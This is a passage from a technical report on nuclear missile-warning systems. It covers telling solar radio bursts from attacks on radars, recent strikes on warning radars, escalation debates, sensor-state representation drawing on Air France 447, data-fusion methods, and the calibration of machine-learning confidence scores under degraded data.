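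A looser match with "solar activity" would have been much weaker evidence. A minor geomagnetic storm was also under way that day, and the first news report, *Solar storm knocks out flight control systems in Sweden* (2015), wrongly blamed disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. *Solar activity during the space weather incident of Nov 4., 2015* (Opgenoorth, Pulkkinen and colleagues, 2016) reports that it took a very thorough investigation to separate the harmless magnetic storm from the radio burst that disturbed the radars. About 1,700 minor geomagnetic storms occur in an 11-year solar cycle, or roughly three a week, so there will often be one close to any outage. To attribute an outage to the Sun, investigators need a solar event that can affect the equipment and that began and ended with the outage.

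Geography is quicker to check, because a clock and a map are enough to calculate where the Sun is above the horizon. In May 1967, this helped forecasters persuade NORAD that the Sun had disturbed its radars. However, the Sun may also cause interference from just below the horizon. On the same afternoon in 2015, an aircraft landing at Thule in Greenland had trouble with its landing guidance while the Sun was 2.9 degrees below the horizon. Marqué and colleagues think the ionosphere may have bent solar radio waves towards the aircraft. The guidance signal was at about 109 MHz, and the ionosphere bends radio waves much more at that frequency than at radar frequencies.

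The direction of the interference is often more informative. In 2015, for example, lines of false aircraft pointed at the Sun. Because the Sun is far away, lines drawn towards it from several radar sites are almost parallel, while lines towards a jammer on the ground or in an aircraft would cross at its position. This method needs at least two radars that still work well enough to measure a direction.

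The 2015 flare triggered no immediate warnings, and the US Air Force's solar network did not cover the frequencies where its radio burst was strongest. An officer who checked only that network could reasonably have ruled out the Sun, and so moved closer to concluding that the cause was an attack. Marqué and colleagues recommend monitoring the whole UHF band, from 300 to 3,000 MHz, in real time, which would also cover the 440 MHz used by the American warning radars of 1967.

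Reports from civil operators can be independent of a military system but may come late. The first news report did not mention the false aircraft in Belgium and Norway, which had not disrupted traffic. Norway's aviation authority described its problems at a conference in 2017. A military command would need an arrangement to ask such operators directly, and should not assume that operators who report nothing were unaffected.

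Equipment diagnostics depend more on the failed system itself than other kinds of evidence do. Technicians checked the landing equipment of the aircraft at Thule and found no defect, which made an outside cause more likely but did not identify it. Automatic self-tests may take seconds, while a full investigation can take months and still leave doubts, as NORAD's did in 1979 and 1980. Clean logs are weaker evidence against a cyberattack than against a broken part, because an intruder who can alter a radar's data may be able to alter its logs.

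The table gives rough times, which assume that someone has arranged the necessary contacts and instruments in advance.

| Evidence | What would suggest a natural cause | How soon | Dependence on the failed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar observations | A burst that starts and stops with the outage | Minutes | None, if the link to the observatory works |
| Geography and Sun angle | Only sites in sunlight fail | Seconds | None |
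| Direction of interference | Lines from separate sites point to the Sun | Seconds to minutes | High, because the radars must still receive |
| Affected frequencies | Strong solar noise at the frequency that failed | Minutes | None with a separate receiver |
| Civil operators | Unrelated equipment fails in the same way | Minutes by telephone, otherwise days to years | Low, though the same storm may cut the links |
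| Equipment diagnostics | A failed part, or no sign of intrusion | Seconds for self-tests, months for a full answer | High |
| Physical damage | Staff at the site report none | Minutes from staff, days or more from images | Low, if staff can still communicate |

A command with only about eight minutes to assess a warning and decide has time to check the Sun's position and solar monitoring data and to telephone the sensor site, but not to wait for satellite images or a laboratory examination. Even if the site is undamaged, jamming or a cyberattack could still have caused the failure.

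### Strikes on warning radars in 2024 and 2026

Armed forces have attacked warning radars in recent wars. In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck two Russian sites built to detect ballistic missiles. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea. At Orsk, some 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, the images showed signs of fire around the facility but no visible damage to the radar.

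The purpose of these strikes was disputed, although nobody seriously doubted that they were attacks. Ukrainian officials said that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces, drones and missiles. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calculated that, because of the Earth's curvature, the Armavir radar could detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only when they were aimed at a narrow sector that includes Crimea. He found it even less plausible that the Orsk radar, which faces Kazakhstan, helped Russia's war effort. The United States told Ukraine it was concerned that Russia might see the strikes as an attempt to weaken its nuclear warning. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of failing to prevent the strikes. Liang does not report any change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces.

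Iran attacked American and allied radars on a much larger scale after the United States and Israel went to war with it on 28 February 2026. In the Associated Press analysis *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings*, Reo, Magdy and Toropin (2026) found that Iran at first concentrated on aircraft hangars and systems that detect incoming strikes. In *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, Scanlon (2026) quotes Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, who sees deliberate targeting in the pattern of strikes on radars, communications and aircraft.

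The clearest loss was a transportable AN/TPY-2 radar in Jordan, which guided THAAD missile interceptors. A US official confirmed that Iran had destroyed it, according to NDTV's *US THAAD Radar System, Worth $300 Million, Obliterated By Iran*. The US Army owns only 13 of these radars. Iran also damaged a large fixed AN/FPS-132 radar in Qatar, of the same family as the American warning radars in Greenland and Britain. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of its three faces. Ground photographs that appeared six weeks later suggested worse damage, but The Aviationist (2026) could not tell from them whether the radar still worked. At the end of October, Reo and colleagues still could not say whether Iran had destroyed it.

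Other reports are less certain. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* describes strikes on radar sites in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where the damage to the radars is unclear. It also reports that a video of a drone hitting a dome in Bahrain led people to claim that Iran had hit a radar. Analysts later concluded from satellite images that the domes had held communications terminals. The Associated Press analysis nevertheless lists Bahrain among the places where Iran destroyed radar enclosures. On 13 November Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed an American early warning radar there, a claim that ABC News' *Iran's Revolutionary Guard says it destroyed a US radar in Bahrain* (2026) describes as unverified.

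The United States hurried to replace the Jordanian radar and, according to two regional officials, moved many aircraft, air defences and communications systems out of the Gulf. It also restricted information. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, refused to discuss the damage, and Reo and colleagues report that official measures delayed the release of satellite images. A radar's owner can learn of a strike from its own staff within minutes, but another country may remain unsure for months. Russia or China might have had to guess how much of the American warning network still worked.

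These strikes make it more plausible that an attacker would target the sensors first. They are weaker evidence of how well officers could identify a disguised attack, since explosions in an open war leave little doubt about the cause. They also make the next alarm harder to check because, as TWZ points out, fewer radars mean fewer ways to find out whether a track is false.

### Can an attack on a radar lead to nuclear war?

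Many warning sensors, including the American infrared satellites, serve both nuclear and conventional purposes, so an enemy might attack them only to win a conventional war. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls this an "incidental attack" because the damage to nuclear warning is a side effect.

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) identifies two ways an attack on the sensors could lead to nuclear use. In the first, "misinterpreted warning", the victim wrongly concludes that the strike is preparation for a nuclear attack. In the second, the "damage-limitation window", the victim fears that it will soon lose the ability to reduce the harm a nuclear war would do to it, and so feels pressure to act early.

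Acton expects new weapons to increase the danger. Infrared satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere and are largely invisible to missile warning radars. If the United States deploys gliders with conventional warheads, Russian satellites that had no part in conventional war before will become useful for detecting them, and the United States will have a new reason to attack those satellites.

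Threats of retaliation might discourage such attacks. In 2018, American nuclear policy raised the possibility of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on warning and command systems. Acton considers this threat disproportionate and thinks adversaries may dismiss it as bluster. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the threat would make more sense if these systems had only nuclear uses, because an attack on them would then clearly signal preparation for nuclear war. Acton would first make officers aware that a strike on a sensor may have a conventional motive, and that adversaries could mistake the officers' own conventional strikes for preparation for nuclear war.

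Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject the argument that dual-purpose systems raise the risk of nuclear escalation. They say that its supporters rarely explain why a leader would choose to start a nuclear war, and that most versions assume a country must use its weapons or lose them. They call this a false dilemma because leaders almost always have other options. They also find no case in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan in which attacks or threats involving dual-purpose systems led to nuclear escalation. In their view, the United States can keep such systems on its target lists.

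The strikes of 2024 fit their account, since Russia lost the use of at least part of a nuclear warning site and did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to fear a Ukrainian nuclear strike. The United States likewise had little reason to fear a nuclear strike from Iran when Iran struck American radars. Acton worries about a direct war between two nuclear powers, and there is very little experience of that.

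Kroenig and Massa argue persuasively that losing a radar would not by itself make a nuclear attack sensible. Their argument is weaker when sensor loss is combined with a false alarm. A government that has just lost a radar will be more inclined to believe the next alarm and less able to check it. It could still choose to wait, as they would say, but it might do so while wrongly believing that missiles were already on their way. A solar storm mistaken for jamming could create the same belief without any attacker.

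### An attack during a real storm

The hardest case is an attack that happens while the Sun is also disturbing the sensors. In the Swedish case, The Register (2016) speculated that Russia might have used the solar storm as cover for testing a cyberattack. The aviation authority's findings did not support this, but an attack during a solar storm is a real possibility for warning systems.

Bayes' rule shows how much a natural explanation should reduce suspicion of an attack. Suppose an attack on a group of radars would certainly disable them all. On a day without an attack, ordinary faults would disable them all with probability 0.001, and a strong solar radio burst would do so with probability 0.5. The table gives the probability that an attack has taken place, given that all the radars have failed. The numbers are invented. The last row assumes the adversary is ten times as likely to attack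 during a burst as at other times.

| Situation when all the radars fail | Peacetime, prior of one in 100,000 | Crisis, prior of one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No solar burst | 1% | 91% |
| Solar burst in progress | 0.002% | 2% |
| Solar burst, and an adversary who favours bursts | 0.02% | 18% |

In a crisis, the burst lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 91 to 2 per cent. That is still above the one per cent that analysts assumed before the failure, and even a burst that was certain to blind the radars would not lower the estimate below one per cent. An officer who reports "it was only the Sun" as proof that no attack is under way is therefore overstating the evidence.

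The tenfold figure in the last row is probably too high for radio bursts, because an attacker could not foresee a burst and would need forces ready to act as soon as one began. During the 2015 burst, the emission measured in Belgium stayed above 100,000 solar flux units for less than four minutes in the first peak and less than half a minute in the second. A geomagnetic storm gives more notice, but it is more likely to degrade a radar than to blind it. An attack may be more likely to overlap with a solar event by chance than by design. At the average rate, about 100 minor geomagnetic storms would occur during an eight-month war.

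A solar explanation also has to cover every sensor that failed. If three radars in sunlight fail during a solar radio burst and a fourth fails on the night side, the burst explains only the first three. Nor can it explain the loss of an infrared satellite's images, or a buried cable that fails at the same moment. Software that attached one label, such as "solar storm", to the whole outage would hide the failures that the label did not explain.

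The other useful check is whether the sensors recover when the solar burst ends, as the Belgian radar did in 2015. If a radar were still not working long afterwards, there would have to be another explanation, such as damage or continued jamming. But the first disturbance in Belgium lasted about 14 minutes, longer than a command would have to make its decision, so this evidence may come too late. If a jammer stopped when the burst did, it might be impossible to tell afterwards that it had been used.

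## How should the system represent sensors that are degraded?

A screen showing no missiles can mean that a working radar searched the sky and found none. It can also mean that the link to the radar has failed, the picture is several minutes old, or solar noise has cut the radar's range. The software therefore needs four separate states: nothing detected, no data, old data, and data of doubtful quality. Message formats can easily merge these states, as NORAD's did in 1980, when the zeros in a line-test message could also be read as a count of no missiles.

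A calculation shows how much the difference matters. As in the earlier example of silent sensors, the chance of an attack, based on intelligence, is one in ten, and a working radar detects 99 per cent of attacks. All the figures, including those for the radar's other states, are invented.

| State | Situation | Chance of no report during an attack | Chance of an attack, given no report |
|---|---|---|---|
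| Nothing detected | Working radar, fresh scan | 1% | 1 in 900 |
| Old data | Half of possible attacks would have come into view since the last scan | 50.5% | 1 in 19 |
| Doubtful quality | Noise leaves a 40% chance of detection | 60% | 1 in 16 |
| No data | The link has failed | 100% | 1 in 10 |

Software that stored all four as "zero missiles" would calculate one in 900 every time. The last row assumes that the link is equally likely to fail with or without an attack. If an attacker might have cut the link, its loss raises the chance of an attack above one in ten. The software can calculate that only if it records the loss as a separate event.

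Airliners have used a simple version of these states for decades. Their standard data format, ARINC 429, reserves two bits of each message for a status code. For most measurements, the four settings are normal operation, no computed data, functional test and failure warning. A test setting would be useful in missile warning, given how often test data reached NORAD's live displays. But the status code covers only faults the sending equipment has detected, so a failing instrument can send a wrong number marked as normal.

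### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The aircraft measured its airspeed with three forward-facing Pitot tubes, which measure the pressure of the oncoming air. All three were flying through the same cloud, and ice crystals probably blocked them at almost the same time.

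The flight control computers normally used the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the other two, the computers rejected it and averaged the other two. This works well when one tube fails, but if two tubes iced over together and gave similar readings, the computers would reject the healthy tube. The designers had added a separate check for several blocked tubes, which responded if the chosen speed fell by more than 30 knots in a second.

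The aircraft's checks detected the problem. The autopilot disconnected, and the control computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

Several computers had detected the conflict between the speeds, but their messages listed its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and not the conflict itself. The pilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings but never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

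The stall warning made things worse. It relied on sensors that measure the wings' angle to the air, which need enough airflow to work. To prevent spurious warnings, the computers treated the angle as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, even though the angle had passed 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he apparently reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it. Under this design, silence could mean either "no stall" or "no valid data".

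Steering bars on the pilots' displays also disappeared and came back several times without the crew doing anything. The BEA thought the bars seemed more credible when they came back, because pilots would assume that bars on the display were valid. Controllers were so used to poor radio contact over that part of the ocean that they treated the aircraft's silence as normal. About six hours passed between the next expected call and the first formal alert.

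The displays were only part of the cause. The BEA also cites the pilots' control inputs and their lack of training in manual flying at high altitude. A lower court cleared Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter in 2023, but a Paris appeals court found both guilty in May 2026, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies deny the charges, and Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the legal battle is expected to continue.

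The BEA asked regulators to study a dedicated warning for when the computers detect such a fault. Missile warning software should likewise display "solar noise has reduced radar A's range" ahead of any list of lost functions. An alarm that loses its data should change to "cannot assess" and stay visible. European regulators later told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds. A radar recovering from interference should also have to give consistent readings for a time before the software relies on it fully.

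Other parts of the comparison do not hold. Ice usually clears from a Pitot tube within a minute or two, while a solar storm or jamming can last for hours. Unlike ice, an adversary who knew about a 30-second rule could exploit it by stopping the jamming for 30 seconds and then feeding in false data. The pilots could also fly without airspeed readings by holding a set nose angle and engine thrust, but officers have no equivalent way to find out whether missiles are coming. The BEA could compare the crash with 17 similar incidents, whereas nobody has a record of a real large-scale missile attack.

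### A record for one reading

A single blocked pitot tube can corrupt several readings. The BEA gives the example of an aircraft flying at 35,000 feet into a 30-knot headwind. When the tube ices over, the aircraft's speed appears to drop from Mach 0.8 to Mach 0.3. The indicated airspeed falls from 272 to 97 knots, the indicated altitude drops by about 300 feet, and the measured outside air temperature rises from −54 to −31°C. The calculated wind changes from a headwind to a 249-knot tailwind. A program that received these values separately might count them as four or five signs of a dramatic change in the flight. If each value came with a record of the sensors used to produce it, the program could trace all the errors to one tube.

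The sudden, absurd tailwind is also evidence that the airspeed is wrong. The computer calculates wind by comparing airspeed with ground speed, which comes from instruments other than the Pitot tubes.

A missile warning system would need a similar record for every reading, including readings that show no missiles. The example below is an invented radar reading during the 10,000-unit solar burst used earlier to calculate a loss of range.

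| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | Doubtful quality |
| Value | No tracks; would detect a warhead out to 2,360 km, normally 4,000 km |
| Time | Measured 14:21:05, received 14:21:07, old after 14:21:35 |
| Sensor health | Self-test passed at 14:20:50; receiver noise 8.2 times normal |
| Environment | Solar radio burst in progress, according to an observatory at 14:21:00; Sun 4° above the horizon |
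| Provenance | Radar A, site computer, cable 3, central computer; live data; no estimated values |
| Shared causes | Solar burst: radars A and B. Site software: radars A, B and C. Relay station: cables 3 and 4. Unknown: all |

The value includes the range searched, so that "no tracks" is weaker evidence when the range has shrunk. The record needs both the time of measurement and the time of arrival, since a slow link can deliver an old picture that looks new. The expiry time should depend on what the radar is tracking, because a warhead travelling at seven kilometres a second covers 210 kilometres in the 30 seconds allowed here.

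The list of shared causes is the hardest field to fill in. Engineers can trace cables and software versions, but the 1961 relay station failure showed that an organisation may not know where its own lines meet. Entering "unknown" reserves some probability for causes nobody has found, as the beta factor does. An officer does not need every field on the main screen. The state and its reason may be enough there, with the other fields one step away.

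The provenance field must also identify values that a program has estimated. *False Sensor-Data Detection Strategy for Post-Hazard Condition Monitoring of Nuclear Systems* (Lee, Sandhu and colleagues, 2024) describes software that finds false readings from vibration sensors on reactor pipes and overwrites them with values that a neural network estimates from the healthy sensors. This may be reasonable for monitoring a pipe, but in missile warning, an unlabelled estimate of what radar A should have detected would look like a second observation, even though it contained only information from the other sensors.

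### Five ways to combine readings

Software can combine these records in several ways, and each treats dependence between sensors differently.

| Method | Main assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying likelihood ratios | The sensors' errors are independent | One shared fault counts as two pieces of evidence |
| Kalman filter | Errors are independent and of known size | Repeated data make the estimate look too precise |
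| Covariance intersection | Each input states its own error honestly | An unreported bias affects the inputs |
| Dempster-Shafer combination | Sources are independent and reliable | Strong conflict can turn a tiny belief into certainty |
| Bayesian network | The model includes the important shared causes | A cause is missing or its probability is badly wrong |

Multiplying likelihood ratios is the simplest method. It estimates the probability that an attack is happening, and it produced the 49 per cent figure that fell to one per cent when a tenth of false alarms had a shared cause. The next two methods estimate where an object is or where it will land.

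A Kalman filter predicts an object's position from the previous estimate and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. The result is a weighted average of the two, as Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, explains, and the less uncertain of them gets more weight. For two independent estimates with variances P₁ and P₂ (the variance is the square of the typical error), the combined variance P follows from:

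1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Suppose two radars each estimate a landing point with a typical error of 10 kilometres. If their errors are independent, combining the estimates reduces the error to 7.1 kilometres. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, a filter that assumes independence still reports 7.1, although the true error is still 10. With ten identical estimates, it reports 3.2. The American system deletes the second copy of a message sent over two links, but this doesn't catch a summary from another command post, which may include the radar's data and look like a new source.

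Engineers call an estimate consistent if the error it states is at least as large as its real average error, a definition set out in *Covariance Intersection-based Invariant Kalman Filtering(DInCIKF) for Distributed Pose Estimation* (2024). The filter's 7.1 kilometres fails this test. Covariance intersection is designed to pass it when nobody knows how the inputs depend on each other. It replaces the sum with a weighted average, using a weight ω between 0 and 1:

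1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

For the two radars, covariance intersection gives an error of 10 kilometres whatever the weight, so a copy adds no false precision. The method can still improve the estimate when sensors have different strengths. Suppose a satellite locates a missile to within two kilometres north to south and ten east to west, while a radar locates it to within ten kilometres north to south and two east to west. Treating their errors as independent gives a combined error of about 2.0 kilometres in each direction, while covariance intersection with equal weights gives 2.8. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, recommends choosing the weight that minimises the total uncertainty.

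This method loses precision when the sensors really are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes the wider uncertainty as deliberate. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) finds that the method can be very conservative, and proposes planning for the worst possible correlation instead. A more serious problem for missile warning is that the guarantee holds only if the inputs don't overstate their own precision. If a disturbed ionosphere shifts both radars' measurements and neither radar's error estimate allows for it, both inputs overstate their precision and the combined estimate may too. The method also can't establish whether the object exists, since the simulated missiles of November 1979 could have had perfectly consistent tracks.

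With Dempster-Shafer theory, the system can assign some of a source's belief to "don't know". If a sensor has no data, the system can assign all of its belief there and leave the result unchanged, which fits the need for a separate "no data" state. Disagreement between sources causes difficulty because Dempster's rule multiplies their beliefs, discards the combinations that contradict each other and scales up the rest to total 100 per cent.

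The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh devised an example of how Dempster's rule can go wrong. In a missile warning version, an infrared program gives 99 per cent to a missile and 1 per cent to a computer fault, while a radar program gives 99 per cent to solar interference and 1 per cent to a computer fault. The computer fault is the only explanation they share, and the product of its two values is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 99.99 per cent and so treats a computer fault as certain, although each program gave it only 1 per cent. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the result is the same however small the two beliefs in a fault are.

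*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* reports that defenders of the rule reply either that users should check the level of conflict first or that at least one source must be unreliable. The second reply suggests a practical fix. If each program moves ten per cent of its belief to "don't know" before the results are combined, the rule gives about 47 per cent each to a missile and solar interference, and one per cent to a computer fault. *An introduction to DSmT* recommends a different rule, which would give 98 per cent to "missile or solar interference". An officer could see from either result that the sensors disagree.

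*Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules* warns that conflict can also make the results unstable, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies rounding errors. Even when sources agree, Dempster's rule requires them to be statistically independent, as Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) point out in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, so it does not protect against a common-mode failure.

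A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of events and the probabilities that link them, can represent such a failure directly. Here "attack" and "test data in the live system" each have arrows to both the infrared and the radar reports. Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 0.0001, and test data enter both streams with the same probability and then always cause two alarms. The sensors otherwise behave as in the earlier examples.

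- Two alarms and no other information: the chance of an attack is 49 per cent.
- An engineer checks that no test data are present, using a check that misses one case in a hundred: the chance rises to 98 per cent.
- The engineer finds a test running that has an even chance of having leaked: the chance falls to about one in 5,000.

The alarms are the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because of the evidence about the shared cause. The other four methods have no natural way to include that evidence. For position estimates, engineers can do something similar by adding a sensor's bias to the unknowns they estimate, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls state augmentation. An ionospheric delay that affects two radars could be one of these unknowns.

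The network can account only for the causes on its list. Adding an "unknown shared cause" with a probability of one in 100,000 lowers the 98 per cent to 89. That probability is a guess, but leaving the cause out is the same as assuming its probability is zero. A Bayesian network is probably the best choice for deciding whether an attack is real, with covariance intersection used to combine tracks whose history is unclear.

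### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All five methods depend on knowing when a sensor is unhealthy, and self-tests will not detect every fault. A monitor can look for inputs unlike those it has received before. A common design predicts each reading from earlier readings and other sensors, then measures the gap between the predicted and actual readings. If the gap stays above a threshold for long enough, the monitor marks the data as doubtful.

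The best recent test with real data comes from a small research reactor at Purdue University. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on eight of the reactor's signals, using only data from normal operation. They then replaced several signals at once with recordings from earlier periods. The system detected the false data with more than 93 per cent accuracy and a false positive rate of less than one per cent. It could also identify which signals were false and distinguish the false data from ordinary anomalies.

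These are good results, but a one per cent error rate could be far too high for missile warning. A monitor that checked every second with that error rate would produce 864 false warnings a day. Dahm and colleagues also acknowledge that false data close to the expected values would escape detection. They argue that such data do little harm in a reactor, because an attacker has to change the readings substantially to cause damage. That argument applies less well to missile warning, because a warning radar's normal reading is an empty sky, and an attacker could hide a real attack by replaying data from an ordinary day.

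One defence against replayed recordings is to add a small random signal, or watermark, that an old recording would not contain. Dahm and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Mo and Sinopoli that a standard fault detector may be no more likely to raise an alarm during a replay attack than when there is no attack, and that a watermark improves detection but makes control somewhat worse. A radar could vary its pulses unpredictably for the same purpose. An infrared satellite only receives signals, so it would need another method.

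Other tests show that detection depends on the kind of fault. Lee and colleagues simulated a pipe in ten earthquakes, then corrupted one or two sensors by freezing their readings at a constant value or adding random noise. When the fault began one second into the recording, correlations between the frozen sensor and its healthy neighbours fell from very strong to very weak. The monitor detects a fault when a sensor stops moving with the others, so a shared fault that pushed all the sensors the same way could leave the correlations high and go undetected.

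*Online intelligent fault diagnosis of redundant sensors in PWR* (2022) addresses shared faults more directly. Its main neural network estimates the pressure in one part of the reactor from five other quantities, such as core power and coolant temperature. Other networks check each quantity against its own recent history. This gives some independence, because a fault in the pressure sensors does not affect the thermometers.

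However, the checking networks were trained on the same range of simulated conditions as the main network, in which the reactor reduced power at rates between 0.5 and 1.0 per cent a minute, and this is a weakness. The additional test used 0.75 per cent, which is inside that range, so it shows that the networks can handle a case between familiar ones, but not how they would behave outside the range they were all trained on.

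Training a monitor on the same data as the main model can make both fail together. Suppose developers train a missile classifier on simulated attacks and use the same simulations to teach the monitor what valid data look like. If a simulation leaked into the live system, as happened in November 1979, the classifier would report an attack and the monitor would accept the data as valid. Data from a real attack might differ more from the monitor's training data than the leaked simulation would. The reverse problem arises if old recordings from solar storms are labeled "quiet sky", because both programs would then learn to treat output from a degraded radar as normal.

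More training examples would help with known faults, but a monitor also needs evidence that does not pass through the sensor it is checking. To identify solar noise, it needs a separate receiver that measures the Sun at the radar's frequency, and to identify test data, it needs the physical state of the switch or computer that runs the test. This evidence should reach the central computer by a different route from the radar data.

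A solar warning should change a reading's state and weight but leave any tracks on the screen, because an attack can happen during a solar storm. The observatory's data need the same four states as the radar's. If the observatory's link fails, the environment field should read "no data", because "quiet Sun" would imply that solar activity wasn't affecting the radar when nobody had checked.

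## How should it state uncertainty, and when should it give no estimate?

Software that keeps such records can work out which readings to doubt. It must still turn the readings into a statement about whether an attack is under way, and the Defense Innovation Unit wants such outputs to carry a confidence score. A score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. Of every hundred detections scored at 90 per cent, about 90 should be real launches. Engineers check calibration by grouping past detections with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that proved correct. The average gap across the groups is the calibration error.

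The crews at Buckley record six to 20 launches a shift, or thousands a year, which is enough to check a score that means "this is a launch". Nobody can check a score that means "this is a nuclear attack" in the same way, because there are no real cases. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a program that reported a one-in-a-million chance of attack every day might be perfectly calibrated for decades and would never warn anyone.

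### Why scores fail on unfamiliar data

A calibration check covers only the conditions in the data used for it. Suppose a program has learned from clear images that a certain pattern means a missile 90 per cent of the time. If detector noise starts producing the same pattern, the program will still report 90 per cent, because its calculation has not changed.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues measured this effect on satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image models, then added simulated cloud, blur or detector noise at five levels. On clean images the classifiers were right 84 per cent of the time on average, with a calibration error of about four percentage points. Accuracy fell to 34 per cent under the middle level of cloud and to 15 per cent under the heaviest. Confidence fell much less, so almost every model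 became overconfident.

Models first trained on satellite or aerial images did worse than models first trained on everyday photographs, with calibration errors of 40 points against 24 under the middle level of cloud. The two groups scored about the same on clean images, so a buyer who compared them only on those would have missed the difference. Lehmann and colleagues suspect that the specialist models' internal representations change too little when an image degrades, so the classifier's confidence stays too high, but they have shown only a correlation. The task was to classify scenes and land types, so the figures will not carry over to missile warning, but overconfidence on degraded images is still worrying for an infrared sensor in a radiation storm.

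*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes unfamiliar data that still contain the answer from unfamiliar data that do not. Better training may help software recognise the plume of a new type of rocket. It cannot recover a plume that solar particles have hidden completely, so in that case the estimate must become less certain.

### Four remedies

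| Remedy | How it works | What it guarantees | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Rescales scores to fit past results | Nothing formal, though it usually works on similar data | New data resemble the old |
| Ensemble | Averages several models and treats disagreement as uncertainty | Nothing formal | The models make different mistakes |
| Conformal prediction | Makes the answer wide enough to cover a chosen share of past cases | At least that share of new cases, on average | New cases arise in the same way as old ones |
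| Abstention | Withholds answers that fail a test | Depends on the test | The test recognises the bad cases |

The most common form of recalibration, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. With two options, for example, dividing by two lowers a probability of 90 per cent to 75 per cent. Engineers choose the number using data held back from training. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs*, Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that this works well on data similar to the training data, but Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that it fell short on data that had shifted away from it, where ensembles performed better.

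Newer models have not solved the problem. Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence using a number chosen to suit clear data, and that number contains no information about degraded data. In the satellite tests, it raised the specialist models' calibration error under the middle level of cloud from 40.0 to 40.3 points. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recalibration could make a model's calibration worse under severe shifts.

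Ensembles helped somewhat in the satellite tests but left large errors. For one model, an ensemble reduced the calibration error by 2.6 points under the middle level of cloud but increased it by 2.7 points under the heaviest. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering problems, such as predicting the strength of old concrete from young samples. Each method gave a range that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time, but outside the training conditions the ensemble's ranges contained it only 60 per cent of the time. These ranges tended to be wider where the errors were larger, so disagreement between models helps to rank estimates from better to worse, but it understates how large the worst errors are.

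Conformal prediction can guarantee how often a margin of error will contain the true value. Suppose a radar has predicted the landing points of 99 test missiles. Engineers sort the 99 errors by size and take number (99 + 1) × 0.95, the 95th smallest. If that error is 12 kilometres, a circle with a radius of 12 kilometres around the next prediction will contain the true landing point at least 95 per cent of the time, however poor the model. This holds only if the next missile is "exchangeable" with the earlier ones, as if all hundred had been drawn from the same pool and shuffled. The guarantee therefore does not cover an enemy missile arriving during a solar storm if the earlier missiles were peacetime tests.

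On familiar data, the conformal methods tested by Lawal and colleagues covered at least 94.6 per cent of cases on every problem. Under the hardest data shifts, the 11 methods that always gave an answer, conformal or not, averaged between 40 and 75 per cent coverage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a similar drop for five models of kidney disease risk with a 90 per cent coverage target. Four met the target on patients from the original dataset, but all five fell below 30 per cent on a second group.

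The closest parallel to a degraded radar is a cheap air pollution sensor on an Italian street, which Lawal and colleagues calibrated on data from March to November and then used through the winter. At most 1.6 per cent of the winter readings on any one measurement fell outside the earlier range, but cold weather and ageing had changed the pollution level that a given reading corresponded to. The 95 per cent ranges from one widely used method contained the true level in only 69 to 74 per cent of cases in each month from December to March. Coverage fell when the season changed, without a gradual decline beforehand. A disturbed ionosphere could cause the same problem in a radar, because an echo delay that looks normal would then correspond to a different distance.

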